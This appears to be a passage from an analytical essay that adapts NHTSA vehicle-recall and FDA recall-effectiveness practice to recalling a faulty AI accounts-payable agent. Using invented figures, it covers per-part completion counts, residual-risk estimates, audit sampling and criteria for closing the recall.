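NHTSA suggests that newer cars have higher recall completion rates because they return to dealers for warranty work and dealers still have the first buyer's contact details. Older cars visit dealers less often and are more likely to have changed hands. The age groups are crude, since about 55% of the recalls covered several model years and NHTSA classified each by its oldest vehicle.

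The effect of delay is harder to separate from other causes. According to NHTSA, 79% of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025 had a final remedy within two months, but those recalls covered only 53% of the recalled vehicles. Larger recalls therefore tended to wait longer for a remedy, and they may have had low completion rates for other reasons. NHTSA built a statistical model to predict completion rates from the manufacturer, the age of the oldest vehicle and the delay. Its predictions came within 10 percentage points of the actual rate for 61% of 3,297 recalls. The larger errors on the other 39% show how much completion depends on things NHTSA does not measure, such as how dangerous owners think the fault is.

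An agent's provider can avoid some of this delay with a partial remedy, such as the hold on changed accounts. Age may matter for agents as well. A business that installed its agent three years ago may have lost the employee who set it up, and the agent has had more time to accumulate items in memory that somebody now has to check.

### Four counts for an agent

An agent recall involves several tasks for each customer, unlike a brake repair, which is usually finished once a mechanic replaces the faulty part. The provider should count the completion of each task separately. The numbers below are invented.

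| Part of the recall | Customers finished | Share | Evidence that a customer is finished |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Software | 9,700 | 97% | The running agent reports version 4.3 and rejects a forged change of bank details |
| Credentials | 9,000 | 90% | The old tokens and keys fail when someone tries them |
| Memory | 7,500 | 75% | Every stored account number matches a confirmed one, and no unrepaired item is in use |
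| Outside effects | 6,000 | 60% | Every false payment, record and message has a correction, a compensation or a documented loss |

Once someone has checked that a customer's agent never accepted a false change, that customer can count as finished for memory and outside effects, just as a recalled car that needed only an inspection counts as remedied. The table has no row for tasks under way because the provider should settle those before it restarts the agent. If it hasn't, it needs a fifth count for those tasks.

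The four shares average 80.5%, but this doesn't show how many customers have had everything done, which depends on how the gaps overlap.

The share of customers who are completely finished could be as low as 22%. The four gaps are 300, 1,000, 2,500 and 4,000 customers, or 7,800 in total. If no customer appears in more than one gap, all 7,800 still lack something, and only 2,200 of the 10,000 customers are completely finished.

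At most 6,000 customers, or 60%, can be completely finished, because only 6,000 have had their outside effects settled. The share reaches this maximum if everyone in the three smaller gaps is also among the 4,000 with unsettled effects.

**The share if the four are independent.** If finishing one part makes a customer neither more nor less likely to have finished another, the shares multiply:

0.97 × 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.60 ≈ 0.39

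About 3,900 customers would then be completely finished.

The gaps are unlikely to be independent. A customer who ignores the recall notice will probably leave several parts undone, so the gaps overlap and the share of customers who have finished all four parts rises above 39%. The provider can also narrow the possible range by using what it knows about particular groups. The 300 customers without version 4.3 are the ones who bought from resellers, and nobody has reached them, so they presumably lack all four parts. If so, the other three gaps contain 700, 2,200 and 3,700 further customers, or at most 6,600 in total. At least 3,100 customers have then finished all four parts, which narrows the range from 22–60% to 31–60%.

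The provider can avoid the calculation by keeping one record per customer with the status of all four parts. However, separate teams often keep their own totals, and a bank may report only how many tokens it has revoked. In that case, the provider should publish the range rather than the average.

### Residual risk

Even a correct count treats every customer alike, although some could lose far more than others. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after the recall measures have been taken. The provider can estimate it by adding up the cases it has not remedied:

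*R* = Σ *eᵢ* × *pᵢ* × *sᵢ*

Each unremedied case *i* is one unfinished part for one customer, so one customer can have several cases. For each case, the exposure *e* is the number of times the fault could cause harm in the chosen period, *p* is the probability that any one of those occasions causes harm, and *s* is the severity of the harm, measured here in dollars.

The next table applies the formula to the four gaps over two weeks. Its inputs are invented, but they reproduce the earlier estimates of $200 per customer from new false changes and $400 from details already in memory.

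| Unfinished part | Customers | Exposure per customer | Probability of harm | Severity | Residual risk |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 300 | 0.5 forged changes | 10% | $4,000 | $60,000 |
| Credentials | 1,000 | 1 set of live credentials | 0.1% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Memory | 2,500 | 2 payments to changed accounts | 4% | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Outside effects | 4,000 | 1 unsettled payment | 25% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
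| **Total** | | | | | **$2,110,000** |

If the provider updated the last 300 copies, it could report 100% software completion, but the residual risk would fall by less than 3%. Almost 95% of that risk comes from memory and outside effects. The sum excludes money that a thief has already spent, because no further measure can change that loss. The last row covers harm that could still happen, such as a supplier running short of cash because its invoice remains unpaid.

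These figures assume that payments are not on hold. The hold prevents 90% of the losses from stored details, so with it in place the memory row would be $100,000, which is a better estimate of the current risk. But the provider eventually has to lift the hold, and it should use the estimate without the hold to decide whether lifting it is safe.

#### How 97% completion can leave most of the risk

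The earlier examples gave every customer the average expected harm of $600. Suppose instead that the 300 reseller customers are large firms that make many big payments, and that thieves target them more often. Suppose also that the provider has finished all four parts for the other customers, and that this removes all of those customers' risk.

| Customers | Number | Payments at risk | Probability of harm | Severity | Expected harm each | Total |
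|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Remedied | 9,700 | 4 | 1% | $5,000 | $200 | $1,940,000 |
| Not remedied | 300 | 30 | 3% | $15,000 | $13,500 | $4,050,000 |

The pre-recall average is $599, almost the same as before. The provider has completed the recall for 97% of its customers but removed only 32% of the risk. If it had reached only the 300 large firms, its completion rate would have been 3%, but it would have removed 68% of the risk.

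Similarly, from 2010 to 2022, Mercedes-Benz had a weighted completion rate of only 12.2% for its Takata recalls, which covered inflators that could kill, compared with 70.2% for its other recalls. The cars still unrepaired were mostly old, with an average model year of 2007, and age was one of the factors NHTSA used to rank the danger, along with exposure to heat and humidity. When parts were scarce, NHTSA scheduled repairs for the riskiest cars first. When staff time is limited, an agent's provider can likewise start by calling the customers with the largest payments to changed accounts.

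The formula's inputs are uncertain because the provider knows least about the customers who haven't been remedied. It might estimate their losses from customers it has already checked, but customers who answer recall notices may also be more careful with payments, so the estimate could be too low. A public notice can also raise the probability, because thieves can read about the flaw and look for companies that still have it. The provider should therefore report a range. If the probability for the 300 large firms were 6% instead of 3%, their residual risk would double to $8.1 million.

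An expected value also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. A 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 counts the same as a certain loss of $50, but a small supplier could survive losing $50 and not $50,000. The provider should list, alongside the total, the largest single losses that are still possible.

### Checking that the recall worked

The FDA does not rely only on a firm's count of corrected products. Its rules ask the firm to carry out effectiveness checks, which verify that customers received the recall notice and took appropriate action. The regulation on recall strategy, as reproduced by FindLaw, sets five levels:

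| Level | Share of recipients the firm contacts | Number for 10,000 customers |
|---|---|---:|
| A | 100% | 10,000 |
| B | More than 10% but less than 100% | 1,001–9,999 |
| C | 10% | 1,000 |
| D | 2% | 200 |
| E | None | 0 |

The firm can contact recipients in person, by phone or in writing. Under eCFR's *Recall communications*, the original notice should give recipients an easy way to report whether they have the product, and the firm should follow up where necessary with those who do not reply. Under eCFR's *Recall status reports*, progress reports list the number of recipients who did not reply separately. An agent's provider should also count them separately, because a customer who has not replied may have fixed everything or may never have opened the email.

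The FDA can also run its own audit checks. Its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* tells staff to consider them for Class I and Class II recalls, and to prefer visits to phone calls, especially for Class I. FDA staff, state officials or outside contractors can do the work. If a correction will come after the notice, as with new software, the manual suggests splitting the audit into checks that customers know about the correction and checks that it has been made. An agent recall needs this split for all four parts, since a clerk who has read about the false account numbers may not have removed them.

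Auditors sometimes find a business that received the product but is missing from the firm's list of recipients. The FDA can then compare the list with invoices and shipping records. Auditors of an agent recall can likewise compare the provider's list with the records used to trace resellers' customers. If they find another 500 installations, the provider has to recalculate every completion rate, because the denominator was too small.

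#### How many customers to audit

Under the manual, if a firm recalling food sold directly to more than 500 businesses, FDA staff would normally check 50 of them in a likely Class II recall and 80 in a likely Class I recall. They would check 200 in a Class I recall involving injuries or an outbreak. With 80 checks, the firm's notification system passes if it missed at most 14 businesses. If the system fails, the FDA discusses improvements with the firm and orders another round of checks half the size of the first.

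This standard would be too lenient for the accounts-payable agent. If 20% of customers had never received the notice, the provider would still have about a one-in-three chance of passing with 80 checks. The limits also apply only to notification, not to how much of the product is still in use. The manual caps the samples partly because audits are unplanned work for FDA staff.

The provider can test the version and behaviour of all 8,500 hosted agents automatically, so it has no reason to sample them. Sampling is more useful for checking memory and outside effects, where a person may have to compare account numbers or call a supplier. If 100 of the 10,000 customers still had a false account in use, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten did, the sample would have to be about 2,600 for the same chance. It is safer to check every customer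 with very large payments.

### When to close the recall

American regulators differ on whether a recall ends. NHTSA says vehicle recalls do not "end" or "expire", so an owner can still ask for the repair after the manufacturer's reporting period is over. But the FDA formally terminates recalls. According to FindLaw's *Termination of a recall*, the firm must first have made all reasonable efforts under its recall strategy, and it must be reasonable to assume that the product has been removed or properly corrected, to a degree that matches the hazard.

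The firm can request termination of the recall by submitting its latest status report and a description of what happened to the product. The FDA reviews these along with its own audit checks and any reports that the product may still be on the market. For Class I recalls and the more dangerous Class II recalls, it may inspect the firm before closing the recall. The local office also needs the agreement of the FDA centre responsible for that type of product to close a Class I recall.

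The infant formula rule sets a stricter standard for success. Under FindLaw's *Termination of an infant formula recall*, the firm must continue the recall until the FDA notifies it in writing that the recall is terminated. The FDA may judge the recall a failure if distributors did not retrieve the formula, or if stocks remain in distribution channels outside the firm's direct control. This is a better model for an agent recall than "all reasonable efforts", because a provider could make every reasonable effort to find the 300 reseller customers and still leave them exposed.

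Outside checks require enough staff. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), by the US Congress's audit office, examined 3,934 device recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024 and found that staff shortages limited the FDA's oversight. The agency aims to terminate a recall within three months after the firm completes it but, according to 24x7, missed this goal in 74% of cases. Class I recalls waited an average of 263 business days, about a year. MedTech Dive reports that officials often lacked the staff to review progress reports or conduct audits in person. They put the riskiest recalls and the early stages first, which is sensible but leaves checking whether a recall worked until last.

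Harm can continue after a recall starts. *Recall Modernization* (2022), a paper from the Association of Food and Drug Officials (AFDO), notes that people continue to fall ill from recalled products they consume after the announcement. For an agent, the comparable evidence is a payment to a false account after the customer's status has changed to "finished". Even one such payment should reopen that customer's case and prompt a search for similar payments.

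#### Evidence for closing an agent recall

A provider should not close a recall based on its own figures, since it has a commercial reason to declare success. If an authority ordered the recall, that authority should decide when to close it. Otherwise the provider should hire an outside auditor who chooses the sample and can contact customers, banks and suppliers directly.

| Evidence | Who should check it |
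|---|---|
| Every known installation has a status, and unresolved ones stay in the count | Auditor, using update logs, sales records and banks' lists |
| The corrected version runs and the old credentials fail | Provider tests every installation it can reach; auditor repeats a sample |
| No unconfirmed account number remains in use | Customer compares the agent's memory with its own supplier records; auditor checks a sample |
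| Every false payment has an outcome, and the supplier knows about it | Customer and its bank; auditor calls a sample of suppliers |
| Residual risk without the hold is below a limit set when the recall began | Auditor or authority, using its own estimates of probability and severity |
| No money goes to a false account during a trial without the hold | Provider and customers' banks |

Suppliers need their own place in these checks because a customer may believe it has settled a payment that the supplier never received.

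Before lifting the hold for everyone, the provider could run a trial with a few hundred customers that have completed the recall. It would lift their hold for 45 days, long enough for most of their suppliers to be paid at least once, and watch every payment to an account that changed during the 90 days of the fault.

Setting the limit on residual risk in advance stops the provider from choosing one that it has already met. Suppose the limit is $100,000 over two weeks. The accounts-payable recall must stay open because its residual risk is $2.11 million, even though 97% of customers have the new software. Repairing the remaining memories and settling the remaining effects would reduce the total to $110,000, still slightly above the limit. The provider would then have to revoke more of the old credentials or find some of the reseller customers.

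It may never find all 300. It could then close the recall for customers who have passed the checks and keep it open for the rest, as car makers do with unrepaired vehicles. The warning would stay online, banks would keep rejecting version 4.2 where they can recognise it, and a customer who discovered an old copy two years later could still get the correction and help tracing payments.
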